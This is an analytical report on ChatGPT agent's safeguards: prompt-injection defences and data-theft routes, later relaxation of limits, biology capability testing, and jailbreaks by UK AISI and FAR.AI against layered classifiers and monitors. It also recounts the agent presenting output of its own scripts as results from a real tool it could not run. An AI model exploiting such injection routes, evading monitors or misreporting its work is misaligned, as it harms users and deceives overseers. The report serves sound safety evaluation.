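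There is little evidence that each limit fixed a fault the testers had found. OpenAI wrote in the system card that human red teaming had informed its work against prompt injection throughout development, but it did not link any limit to a particular finding. Operator already had watch mode and user confirmations before anyone tested the merged agent. The limits on memory and the terminal fit the testers' focus on data theft, so their work may well have influenced both. But OpenAI could have reached the same limits by thinking about the design, as it had already cut off deep research's code tool from the internet.

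### What the agent could read

ChatGPT's memory keeps details from past conversations, such as where a user lives or what they are working on, for use in later ones. OpenAI switched it off for the agent at launch so that attackers could not use planted instructions to extract those details. This probably also stopped attackers from planting false memories that would influence later sessions, though OpenAI did not mention that benefit. But it did not protect data that entered the session in other ways, such as an email the agent had just read. Users also had to repeat their preferences for each task.

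The agent's browser, by contrast, kept cookies between sessions. Websites use these small files to recognise returning visitors, and they remained until the user cleared them or the website's own policy ended them. The agent could therefore still be logged in to a user's airline account even if it had no record of which airline the user preferred. In the launch post, OpenAI described a setting that deleted all browsing data and logged the agent out of every site with one click, but users had to remember to use it.

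Connectors could only read data, so a planted instruction to delete a user's files or email their contacts could not succeed through them. To let the agent act on an account, the user had to take the separate step of logging it in through the browser.

The Gmail connector's read-only rule did not prevent theft. In the help page's example, the agent could still read the password reset code through the connector and type it into the attacker's site. Once a user had logged the agent in to their mail through the browser, the rule no longer protected that account.

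Takeover mode, in which the user controlled the browser, kept the password from the model, so a planted instruction could not make the agent reveal it. However, an attacker who could direct a logged-in agent would not need the password to read the user's messages. According to OpenAI's help page, the agent took no screenshots during takeover. Screenshots from the rest of the task stayed in the conversation history until the user deleted the chat, after which OpenAI removed them from its systems within 90 days.

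OpenAI also kept a list of websites that the agent could not visit through its browser or connectors. Agent mode was off by default for Enterprise customers, who could restrict it to certain staff, choose which connectors it could use and ask OpenAI to block particular sites. But the compliance logs that companies could inspect covered only the agent's conversations, not actions such as its use of the virtual computer. An employer investigating a leak might therefore find the employee's request but not the action that leaked the data.

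### What the agent could send out

Code running in the terminal could have uploaded a user's files to an attacker's server. To prevent this, OpenAI limited the terminal's network access to GET requests, which programs use to fetch files rather than upload them. The agent could use these requests only to download images and certain datasets (such as widely used government ones), along with information associated with them.

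Restricting what the terminal could fetch mattered as much as restricting it to GET requests, because even a GET request can carry stolen text in the web address it asks for. An attacker could not use an official government site to collect data this way, but OpenAI did not state whether images could come from any website. If they could, a request for an image on the attacker's own server might still have carried data out, unless another safeguard blocked it. The terminal was more restricted than an ordinary computer but less restricted than deep research's code tool.

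The limit also did not apply to the visual browser, where the agent scored as low as 67% on resisting data theft. OpenAI could not stop the browser from sending information altogether, because the agent has to fill in forms for tasks such as booking a table.

Automated monitors and filters covered some of the remaining routes. OpenAI said it valued them because it could add information about a new attack as soon as it learned of one, whereas changing the model's behaviour requires more training. This helps most once someone has noticed an attack, so the monitors would protect the first users to encounter a new technique only if it resembled an old one. OpenAI did not publish how many attacks the monitors caught or how often they interrupted harmless tasks, and it left some of its other protections out of the system card.

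### What needed the user's attention

Watch mode applied when the agent used the visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account. For the rest of the task, the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This gave the user a chance to stop an attack in progress and reduced the risk that an attacker could use a logged-in account for a long time unnoticed.

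Watch mode applied only to the visual browser, so the agent could read the same mailbox through a connector without anyone watching. OpenAI published no test of how reliably the system recognised sensitive sites. It also listed watch mode as a safeguard against users who gave the agent harmful tasks, but those users would be the ones watching, so having to stay at the screen would at most slow them down.

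User confirmations applied more widely, to any action with consequences. They let the user check the details and correct or cancel the action, which protected against ordinary mistakes, such as ordering the wrong product, as well as attacks. But the model itself had to request the confirmation, so a planted instruction that led the agent to send an email might also lead it to act as if the user had already agreed.

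Finally, OpenAI advised users to disable connectors that a task did not need. Its help page also advised them to avoid sensitive logins, log out afterwards and not give open-ended instructions such as "Check my email and handle everything." An agent updating a spreadsheet doesn't need access to Gmail, and without that access an attacker can't use it to steal the user's emails.

But the advice works only for tasks that don't need both private data and the open web. The briefing on client meetings that OpenAI suggested at launch needs both. A careful user could put less data at risk by connecting the calendar but not email, but the clients' names would still be in the session when the agent opened a stranger's web page.

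### How well the agent asked and refused

The table gives OpenAI's results for confirmations, mistaken sharing and refusals. For most of these tests, OpenAI gave no score for Operator.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator on o3 | Operator on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked before an action that required confirmation | 91.0% | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| Asked before changing editing permissions | 100.0% | No score | No score |
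| Asked before sending high-stakes messages | 99.9% | No score | No score |
| Asked before completing financial transactions | 100.0% | No score | No score |
| Did not share sensitive data by mistake | 8 of 8 tasks | No score | No score |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89.0% | 98% | 92% |
| Refused disallowed financial tasks, such as gambling | 97.0% | No score | No score |
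| Refused tasks that invade someone's privacy | 98.5% | No score | No score |
| Refused high-stakes decisions based on sensitive personal data | 10 of 10 tests | No score | No score |

The first score means the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were false negatives, apparently meaning that the agent did ask and the test missed it. The 1.1-point gap between the agent and Operator on o3 is too small to matter. With separate samples, ruling out chance would take about 4,900 cases per model.

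The score also doesn't count unnecessary requests, so an agent that asked before every click would get 100%, even though it would be very annoying to use. Without a figure for how often the agent interrupted users unnecessarily, readers can't tell whether it struck a good balance between asking too little and asking too much.

The near-perfect results for critical actions are more reassuring, since skipping a request for confirmation matters far more before a payment than before a restaurant enquiry. They are evidence that the agent rarely failed to ask during normal work. But OpenAI reported them as tests of the agent's own mistakes, and its descriptions don't mention planted instructions, so the results don't show how often a hijacked agent would still have asked.

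The test of mistaken sharing was too small to show precisely how often the agent leaks data. An agent that failed 31% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of passing all eight. The result makes very frequent failures unlikely, but it could have come from an agent that almost never leaks data or from one that does so in one in ten risky tasks.

The clearest decline was in refusing high-stakes financial tasks, which the agent failed to do more than five times as often as Operator on o3. OpenAI did not explain the decline or publish the number of cases it tested, but about 60 per model would be enough to make a gap of this size statistically significant.

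Even if the agent failed to refuse a transfer, it was supposed to ask the user before completing the transaction, and a logged-in bank account should have triggered watch mode. These safeguards could stop a transfer that came from a planted instruction or a misunderstanding. They would do little for a user whom a scammer had deceived into wanting the transfer, because that user would approve it. The main protection in that case was the agent's refusal, which had become weaker.

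### The cost of supervision

Watch mode required users to be present while the agent worked on sensitive sites. If a scheduled task involved such a site and nobody was there, the agent would pause until the user came back. This limited how much time the agent could save its users, who could otherwise do something else while it worked. A task could take half an hour, the phone app sent a notification when it was finished, and users could schedule a task to repeat every Monday morning.

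Users are also poor at this kind of supervision. A user can leave a conversation open and move the mouse now and then without reading what the agent is doing. Even a careful user might miss an attack, because the attacker's instructions can be invisible and the agent's response may look like a normal step in the task.

With confirmations, the user only needs to pay attention when the agent asks for approval. But a request is useful only if the user reads it, and people who have approved many harmless actions may start approving them automatically. More frequent requests can therefore make each one less effective, though reducing them leaves more decisions to the model. OpenAI published no study of whether real users noticed bad actions when asked to approve them.

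### Which limits OpenAI later loosened

OpenAI had expected from the start to change the limits. In the system card, it said it might revisit watch mode, the terminal restrictions and the decision to disable memory. In the launch post, it said it would keep adjusting how much oversight the agent required from users, to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe.

There is little sign that OpenAI loosened the limits on ChatGPT agent itself. The entries for 17 July and 8 August 2025 in the agent's own release notes mention no looser limits. The general release notes show that in October 2025 the agent gained access to a Slack connector, which could bring in a user's channels and direct messages. This let the agent read more data but gave it no new way to act. The larger changes came in 2026, first in other parts of ChatGPT and then in the agent's successor, ChatGPT Work.

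**Some connectors gained the ability to change data and send email in 2026.** By March, OpenAI had renamed connectors "apps", and it later packaged many of them as "plugins". On 27 March, it released new versions of the Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox apps, some of which could now make changes as well as read data. From April, the Outlook apps could also send email from a shared mailbox and cancel or delete events in a shared calendar. From 8 June, paying users who had connected Gmail or Outlook could have ChatGPT draft an email in a conversation and send it from there once they approved it.

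These changes may never have reached ChatGPT agent, since its help page continued to describe apps as sources of data for research. Letting a connector act could also be safer than the alternative in 2025, which was to log the agent in to the whole website and give it the same access as the user. A connector that can only draft and send messages can do less than a logged-in browser, and OpenAI now advises users to choose a connected app over the browser when either could do the job.

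**Users could reduce the number of confirmations.** On 18 June 2026, OpenAI introduced a setting for connected apps that let users choose whether ChatGPT always asked before using an app, asked only before making changes, or asked only before making important changes.

In September, OpenAI changed the default for new connections to health data so that ChatGPT could use the data when relevant without asking each time, unless users had altered their general settings. It still asked before sensitive actions, such as emailing the data to someone. OpenAI justified the change by saying that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to skip these requests. This is some of the best available evidence of how people respond to frequent confirmations, although it concerns reading data rather than spending money. It shows that many users find the requests unnecessary, but not whether skipping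 them is safe.

**Memory drew on more private data.** From May 2026, ChatGPT could personalise answers for Plus and Pro users with material from their files and a connected Gmail account, as well as past chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists connected apps among memory's possible sources. OpenAI did not announce that it had turned memory on for ChatGPT agent, but it gave memory to dots in September 2026, so it no longer withheld memory from every agent that acts on a user's behalf.

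**With ChatGPT Work, users no longer had to watch the agent.** OpenAI explained in July 2026 that a task could continue in the background after the user left the conversation. The cloud browser was at first limited to public sites, and a task stopped if it reached a login or a payment. Because the browser had no logged-in accounts, letting it run unattended was a smaller risk than it would have been for ChatGPT agent.

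OpenAI presented the logins it allowed from 25 August as a way to hand off a task and step away while ChatGPT kept working. Its examples included booking an appointment at a US motor vehicle office, filling out passport renewal forms and checking the cost of an X-ray through an insurance portal. A year earlier, in July 2025, the agent stopped if its user left while it was on a sensitive logged-in site.

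Users' logins usually remained active after a task ended. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*, OpenAI's separate login form keeps the password from the model, but the session stays on a computer at OpenAI. ChatGPT can use it again for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. ChatGPT agent had also kept its cookies, but only the new agent could use a saved login while nobody was watching.

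OpenAI did not remove supervision altogether. It moved the checks from the whole session to particular moments:

- Before the user logs in, a second model checks the request and the site for signs of phishing. The user can also inspect the page's address and a preview of the form.
- Before ChatGPT opens a new website, it asks for permission by default. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes two looser settings. Under "Auto approve", ChatGPT checks the site itself, while "Always allow", which OpenAI discourages, permits every site.
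- Before a booking, a payment or another action that would be hard to undo, ChatGPT asks for confirmation, even on a site the user has already approved.

This arrangement has an advantage over watch mode because a user is more likely to read one important request than to watch a browser closely for half an hour. But it leaves a gap that watch mode tried to cover, since data can be stolen without a booking or payment. If a planted instruction led the agent to copy something from an insurance portal into an ordinary form on an approved site, the model would have to classify this as an action that needed permission. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists sharing personal information among the actions that require confirmation in its desktop browser. For the cloud browser, OpenAI describes the rule as covering actions that are hard to reverse or that create a commitment,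 which fits a payment more clearly than a leak.

**Outsiders could start a task.** On the same day in August, OpenAI let Plus and Pro users create tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel or a GitHub project receives a proposed change. With ChatGPT agent, an attacker had to plant instructions and hope the agent would find them. If a task reads every new email, anyone who knows the user's address can start it and supply some of the text it reads. Actions that require approval still wait for the user, so the outcome again depends on whether the model recognises that it needs to ask.

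Dots went further by working continuously between conversations, and users defined what a dot could do on its own. By then OpenAI had much stronger test results against planted instructions than it had published for ChatGPT agent, which gave it a better case for requiring less supervision. But it had allowed unattended work on logged-in sites more than a week before it released Astra, the more resistant model that powers dots.

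OpenAI kept some limits in place. When it introduced a feature for connecting bank accounts in May 2026, it let ChatGPT analyse spending but not move money, pay bills or place trades. The next month, it gave every logged-in user the option to turn on Lockdown Mode, which reduced the risk of data theft by restricting live browsing, deep research, file downloads and agent mode. This was OpenAI's strongest protection against a hijacked agent for people with especially sensitive data, but it removed much of what made the agent useful.

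## Why did OpenAI treat the agent as highly capable in biology?

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology because its earlier models were already close to that threshold and the agent was slightly more capable. OpenAI acknowledged it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached the threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, recommended the classification as a precaution.

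In tests, the agent did about as well as o3 on most biology questions and better when a task required finding and combining scattered publications. It did worse when it had to run specialised software.

### How OpenAI defines High

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a model as High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

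Under the 2021 baseline, a novice using the agent should be compared with one using search engines and textbooks. A model could be barely more helpful than o3 and still give a novice far more help than was available in 2021. Most of OpenAI's published results compare the agent with o3 or with human experts, so they don't directly measure the improvement over 2021 that the definition refers to.

The second threshold, Critical, is above High. A model reaches it if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a threat from start to finish without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. In the 2025 framework, it committed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

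OpenAI runs automated tests and chooses in advance, for each one, a score that indicates the model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group doesn't rely on any single score. It reviews the results along with other evidence, such as how reliable the tests are, and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

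In the agent's system card, OpenAI compared the agent's biology scores with those of human experts but did not give the threshold scores it had set in advance. Readers therefore can't tell whether the agent reached any threshold or whether OpenAI based its decision entirely on judgement.

### Why small gains were enough

For months, OpenAI had been warning that its models were near the High threshold. It described deep research as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group found that o3 and o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, did not reach High in any category. OpenAI reported in their system card that both models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It considered the risk limited because these experts already knew a lot, but it expected future models to cross the High threshold soon.

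A month before the agent's launch, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) repeated this forecast and still placed o3 below High. OpenAI also admitted that its assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a biological weapon and could not definitively predict misuse. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that Anthropic had also taken precautions, activating new safeguards when it released Claude 4 in May because of the model's potential to aid biological and nuclear threats.

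OpenAI argued for classifying the agent as High because several recent improvements, each of which could look minor on its own, could together put a model over the threshold. A company that compares each new model only with the previous one might report no significant change every time and miss how much its models had improved overall.

This is a good reason not to rely on comparisons with the previous model, but it does not show where the threshold is. The same argument would support classifying any slightly better model as High once its predecessor was close to the threshold. OpenAI used the argument to justify acting under uncertainty, which is a weaker claim than saying the agent had crossed the threshold.

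The classification also covered chemistry, although OpenAI mainly tested biology. The company considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones and uses the biology results as an indicator for both.

Until the spring of 2025, OpenAI had been confident that its models were safe to release because their capabilities were limited. Once it decided to treat the agent as highly capable in biology, it had to show that its safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and account bans, would keep a potentially dangerous capability from people who might misuse it.

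### The automated biology tests

OpenAI ran four sets of biology questions. In one, models wrote long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI developed the questions and marking rubrics with Gryphon Scientific. An older model graded the answers, after OpenAI had checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's. Both the agent and o3 with browsing scored above 20% at every stage. OpenAI had warned in April that this test was reaching saturation, so it was of little use for distinguishing newer models.

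The other three tests had human scores for comparison.

| Test | What the model had to do | Human scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Answer 350 unpublished questions, some with images, about laboratory problems | Average: 40% | No gain over earlier models; all of them scored above 40% |
| ProtocolQA | Explain in its own words how to fix 108 faulty laboratory procedures | Median expert: 42%; expert consensus: 54% | Highest score of any model, but below 42% |
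| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Choose answers to questions that normally require contacts in the field or hands-on experience | 80th-percentile expert: 63%; expert consensus: 80% | Between 63% and 80%, like the other models tested |

The virology result is weak evidence about whether the agent had reached the High threshold. Even GPT-4o, a much older model, beat the human average, so beating it can't be enough to make a model dangerous. The agent also scored no better than models that OpenAI had placed below the threshold.

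The 40% average may also make the questions sound easier than similar tests are for specialists. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, a related set from SecureBio. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on that test, on questions from their own areas. OpenAI's questions were multiple-choice with one correct answer, which may explain part of the difference. The two sets also differ in size, so a score on one can't be compared directly with a human score on the other.

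The agent's ProtocolQA result is the clearest sign of the incremental progress OpenAI described. OpenAI removed the answer options from the original multiple-choice test, so the model had to work out why a procedure had produced a bad result. The agent scored highest among the models. The human scores came from scientists who each had more than a year of laboratory experience.

On a test of only 108 questions, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about nine points. All the models answered the same questions, so comparisons between them are more reliable than that margin suggests. But OpenAI's error margins mostly reflect how much a model's answers vary between attempts, and the company warned that they can be too narrow for small tests. The agent's first place is therefore weak evidence of a real gain in troubleshooting skill.

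The tacit knowledge test is the most worrying because it covers information that is hard to find in books. Every model in OpenAI's comparison outscored a scientist at the 80th percentile of the PhD group on it.

The agent's results on the last two tests may differ because of the tests' format. A model can often pick the right answer from a list without being able to produce it. A novice with a failed experiment has no list to choose from, so ProtocolQA is closer to the help a novice would need. The agent still scored below the median expert on that test.

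### What the tools added

The strongest evidence of a new ability came from SecureBio, which compared the helpful-only agent with o3 on hard questions, which o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten attempts, and on control questions, which o3 always got right. If web research allowed the agent to answer questions that o3 could not, the agent should outscore o3 on the hard ones.

SecureBio tested the agent on 15 hard questions and 10 control questions from the Virology Capabilities Test. Like o3, the agent answered the control questions and failed the hard ones.

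The agent did, however, outperform o3 on World-Class Biology, SecureBio's test of expertise that few scientists have. SecureBio picked ten questions that o3 usually got wrong and that required a thorough literature search. Some answers appeared in only one publication, and others had to be pieced together from several. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

Ten questions is a very small sample. If the agent had the same 15% chance as o3 of getting each question right, it would score four or more about 5% of the time. SecureBio had also chosen questions that o3 did poorly on, so another model with different strengths might do better even if it were no more capable overall. But SecureBio chose the hard virology questions in a similar way, and the agent showed no gain there, which makes it more likely that the literature search raised the agent's score.

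SecureBio's two virologists, who had six and ten years of laboratory experience with dangerous human viruses, questioned the agent manually. They found it gave more accurate citations and web addresses than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to find. They also found it could handle requests with many parts in a single conversation, combining background knowledge, experimental design, procedures and practical help. With earlier models, a user would have had to ask for each separately and combine the answers.

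SecureBio concluded that the agent did better than o3 on tasks that benefited from retrieving and analysing several sources, and about as well on tasks that benefited little from this. In its view, the improvement gave the agent some new abilities that would be especially useful to a malicious user. The agent was also more accurate than o3 at judging which approaches could cause the most harm with the least effort.

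This pattern fits a product that combined a model like o3 with better research tools. The tools could make it more useful even without much added knowledge of biology. A person could have found the same papers in 2021, but only by knowing what to look for, reading many irrelevant ones and working out how the useful ones fit together. A central question in the High classification is whether saving that labour counts as "meaningful" help, and a test with one correct answer per question can't settle it.

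The day after launch, Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* similarly found that the agent appeared riskier than earlier models on some tests, including World-Class Biology, and about as risky as o3 on others.

### Where the tools failed

The agent was less impressive when SecureBio gave it three technical tasks to carry out. In one, it wrote code to design DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique and got a perfect score in nearly every run. In another, which involved getting past an established control on access to pathogens, it partly succeeded and avoided an error that had often stopped earlier models.

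The third task required the agent to use a biological design tool to generate protein sequences. The agent could not install or run the tool, so it did some research, wrote its own scripts as a substitute and presented their output as results from the real tool. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures.

Invented results would mislead anyone who relied on them, including legitimate scientists. They could also slow down malicious users until they discovered the problem. But OpenAI could hardly count on this as protection, because a better model or a small change to the software might remove the failure. Limits on the terminal's network access may have partly caused the failure, since installing a tool usually means downloading it. If so, the task measured the product's restrictions as well as the model's skill.

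The change to the product during testing, after which the agent gave short answers instead of doing long research, also made some of the evidence less reliable. It affected two of SecureBio's unpublished tests, one on practical work with high-risk human pathogens and the other on general molecular biology. SecureBio had selected only five hard questions and five control questions from each. The agent's low scores on these questions probably reflect the change more than its knowledge.

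The pathogen test was especially relevant to OpenAI's decision, but it produced no reliable result. OpenAI did not report that SecureBio repeated the test after the problem appeared. The poor scores can't show that the agent was safe, because a user with the working version could have used its full research abilities.

### Who the experts thought would benefit

After their three- to five-hour sessions, the seven biosafety and biosecurity experts OpenAI had invited filled out a survey on how well the agent did and how much it might help different kinds of users. They rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10.

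The 77% score is a rating, not the share of tasks the agent completed. It covers only tasks that the experts chose to attempt, and no comparison group worked without the agent. The score is useful mainly because the experts could follow up on weak answers and judge whether the advice would work in practice.

On questions that didn't require tools, the experts rated the agent on average as highly as a subject specialist. They gave it lower scores on tasks that required tools, partly because of incomplete answers and technical faults. This is compatible with SecureBio's finding that the largest gains were on research tasks, because looking up and combining papers is much simpler than operating design software. Both groups saw problems when the agent had to operate such software.

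The experts thought the agent could greatly help graduate students and researchers from other fields who had laboratory experience and good judgement. It might reduce days of their research to minutes. An inexperienced user, such as an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology, would still need practical skills and the ability to recognise bad advice. The agent also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

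These findings only partly fit the High threshold. OpenAI defines a novice as someone with a basic technical background, which sounds more like the undergraduate than the graduate student. The experts saw the greatest benefit for people already past that level, but they also worried about a novice with enough resources and persistence to continue despite mistakes.

OpenAI's analysis of biological risk considered not only novices but also experts who might use the agent to create, modify and deploy known threats. The official High threshold did not cover this second risk, but OpenAI decided to protect against it too. The seven experts' findings support this concern more directly than they support the claim that a novice could succeed.

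Signature Science's biosecurity and chemistry experts designed scenarios to test whether the agent, before OpenAI added safeguards, could help create new threats. They found that it could summarise published research on the subject but did not significantly help them design new threats that were both feasible and dangerous. They rated none of the conversations as Critical.

This was reassuring about the threshold above High, which concerns new threats. It was much weaker evidence about High, because a model that can't help invent a weapon might still help someone reproduce a known one. OpenAI later ran a controlled study with novices, but none of the capability tests measured whether people could do the laboratory work.

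### Cybersecurity and AI research stayed below High

OpenAI did not apply the same precaution to the framework's other two categories. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate either complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The agent performed much like o3 on both types of test OpenAI used.

In the "capture the flag" challenges, OpenAI gave each model 12 attempts at a task and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The agent did slightly better than o3 and o4-mini on university-level tasks and slightly worse on secondary-school and professional ones. OpenAI had made the set harder since April, and models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new version than on the old one, so the results can't be compared with those in o3's system card.

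The other test used two simulated computer networks. In the more realistic one, the model had to break into the systems of a small online shop and steal sensitive data. In the simpler one, it had to move between two machines and gain higher access rights. No model completed either attack on its own or when given a rough plan. When OpenAI supplied part of the solution as code, the agent, o3 and o4-mini completed both with high accuracy.

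The agent found the username for the shop's web server more often than the other models did, but OpenAI thought it had probably guessed. Researchers need to check how a model reached a result, because anyone looking only at the count would have inferred progress in breaking into the network.

OpenAI focused on capture-the-flag runs without browsing, but the agent's clearest gains in biology came from searching for and combining information. If its research tools also made it better at cyberattacks, these tests would have missed much of the improvement. The results support OpenAI's view that the underlying model had not advanced much over o3 in cybersecurity, but they are weaker evidence that the same was true of the complete product.

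A model reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI tested the agent on 97 multiple-choice questions based on its job interviews, 477 software problems, code changes written by its staff and the replication of ten AI research papers. OpenAI found no improvement relevant to this risk. On the research papers, the agent scored about the same as o3 with or without browsing, even though the code for some was available online.

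The cybersecurity result did not hold for later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* treats GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in both cybersecurity and biology.

### Was the classification justified?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who reviews AI companies' safety claims, agreed that the agent might give novices meaningful help, but argued that OpenAI had not ruled this out for its earlier models either. He pointed out that o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI had never explained why it thought this level of ability would not help a novice.

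The agent's results make this objection hard to dismiss. The agent did no better than o3 on OpenAI's virology test or on SecureBio's hard virology questions. Its lead on ProtocolQA was small, and its most striking advantage was on a set of ten questions. If these results were enough to justify treating the agent as High, similar precautions for o3 would have been reasonable.

OpenAI seems to have treated the agent as highly capable in biology more because it had changed how it handled uncertainty than because it had discovered a large new danger. In April, it kept o3 below the High threshold but warned that its next models might reach it. In July, it treated the agent as High because it could not be confident that the agent was still below the threshold. This approach is a better way to deal with a possible catastrophe, but OpenAI did not explain why the change should begin with the agent.

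In practice, the two models differed less than their classifications suggest. OpenAI had already introduced early versions of its biological safeguards for o3 and used the experience to improve them. But OpenAI had to complete a formal report for the agent showing that its safeguards were sufficient, which it did not have to do for o3 because o3 was officially below High.

The definition of High is also vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 policy, points out that the definition does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% or 100% of novices to create a threat. If 10,000 novices tried, that would be the difference between one success and 10,000. A single success could be catastrophic, so there is a case for setting the threshold very low. But no ordinary study is large enough to detect such a rare outcome, and a test that finds little benefit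 for the average novice could miss it.

The word "definitive" is therefore less informative than it sounds. OpenAI could have lacked definitive evidence because the agent wasn't capable enough, because OpenAI's tests were too weak, or because the company hadn't decided exactly what would count as definitive. Stein-Perlman also found it unclear which test results would have concerned the company.

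Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision, saying he could not be sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm but that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*). He argued that models no longer provide only information that people could find through search. He also considered knowledge and laboratory skills a more important barrier for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because the materials for biological weapons are easier to get.

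The headline of that article overstates the evidence, as does Nolan's explanation that the classification means the model can help novices create known threats. OpenAI chose the classification as a precaution because this might be true. The article also reports the lack of definitive evidence, but someone who read only the headline could easily think OpenAI had confirmed the risk.

Nikki Teran is a consultant at NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, she praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence and called this approach essential for emerging technologies. She argued that there is often little time to establish good rules for a technology that can be used for both good and harm.

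The case for precaution depends on how much harm each possible mistake could do. Unnecessary safeguards would mean vague answers or refusals for some scientists with legitimate questions, while leaving out safeguards that were needed might lead to thousands of deaths. If the second harm is 1,000 times greater than the first, fully effective safeguards are worthwhile when the chance that they are needed is above 0.1%. If they would prevent only half the harm, the chance must be above 0.2%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why OpenAI could reasonably act on fairly weak evidence.

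This argument supports classifying the agent as High. It also strengthens the objection about o3, because the chance that o3 needed strong safeguards was probably above such a low bar too. The argument depends on the safeguards working, and Teran left open how well they would resist jailbreaks, how quickly OpenAI could detect malicious users and how it would decide which researchers could have less restricted access.

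Transformer was concerned that such decisions depended on each company's willingness to be careful. A week before the agent's release, xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing safety information. The safeguards that OpenAI's classification imposed on its own product did not limit what people could get from a competitor.

### How OpenAI classified later models

OpenAI continued to classify its major models as High in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* lists both GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-5.5 as High. On a private test based on real laboratory procedures, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. For the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" the models as High, the same wording it had used for ChatGPT agent.

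Outside tests suggest that OpenAI was right to expect rapid progress. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that Sol scored 68% on World-Class Biology, about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5. That score isn't directly comparable with the agent's four correct answers out of ten, because SecureBio had chosen those ten questions for their difficulty. Sol also scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests.

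The comparison with human experts is approximate because they often answer only part of a test, as SecureBio notes in its account of another OpenAI model. Still, the agent's failure to match the median scientist on ProtocolQA was one of the better reasons to doubt that it should be rated High. Such doubt is much harder to justify for Sol, though written tests still can't show whether a novice could carry out its advice in a laboratory.

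## Could testers get past the biological safeguards?

Testers got past the safeguards several times before release. UK AISI found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and FAR.AI found three ways past some but not all of the safeguards. OpenAI patched the seven jailbreaks, and UK AISI considered the safeguards much stronger by the end of its work. But when OpenAI reused the agent's monitors for GPT-5 three weeks later, UK AISI again found an attack that evaded every layer.

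These failures mattered because OpenAI's case for releasing the agent depended on the safeguards.

### The four layers

OpenAI first worked with biosecurity experts to determine how someone might use the agent to turn a known virus into a weapon. They looked for the steps that an attacker could not skip and where AI would help most. OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. The safeguards therefore had to block dangerous answers and catch users who kept asking for them.

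OpenAI sorted biological content into three categories, which Teran compared to a traffic light. Red covers weapons assistance that has almost no legitimate use. Yellow covers practical help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating agent such as a virus. This help is "dual-use" because a vaccine researcher might need it as much as an attacker. Green covers general explanations that would not enable anyone to do laboratory work.

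Four layers of protection used these categories:

1. **Trained refusal.** OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and never to give detailed, usable help on dual-use topics. It could still answer dual-use questions in general terms.
2. **Topic classifier.** A fast model checked whether content was related to biology and, if so, passed it on.
3. **Reasoning monitor.** A slower model read what the classifier had passed on, decided which category it belonged to and blocked it if it was too dangerous to show.
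4. **Account bans.** Automated systems and human reviewers, including experts in biological threats, looked for users who were trying to create a threat. OpenAI could ban them, try to stop them from returning under other accounts and, in extreme cases, notify law enforcement.

The classifier and the monitor checked all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers. Checking only the answers would have been riskier for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent can do much of its work before it answers.

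OpenAI designed the first three layers to stop each dangerous answer, and used bans to deal with users who persisted. Teran wrote, incorrectly, that OpenAI had concentrated on detecting long patterns of misuse instead of trying to block every dangerous question.

### How the automated layers scored

OpenAI published recall and precision scores for the three automated layers. Recall is the share of the content a layer should flag that it does flag, and precision is the share of flagged content that should have been flagged.

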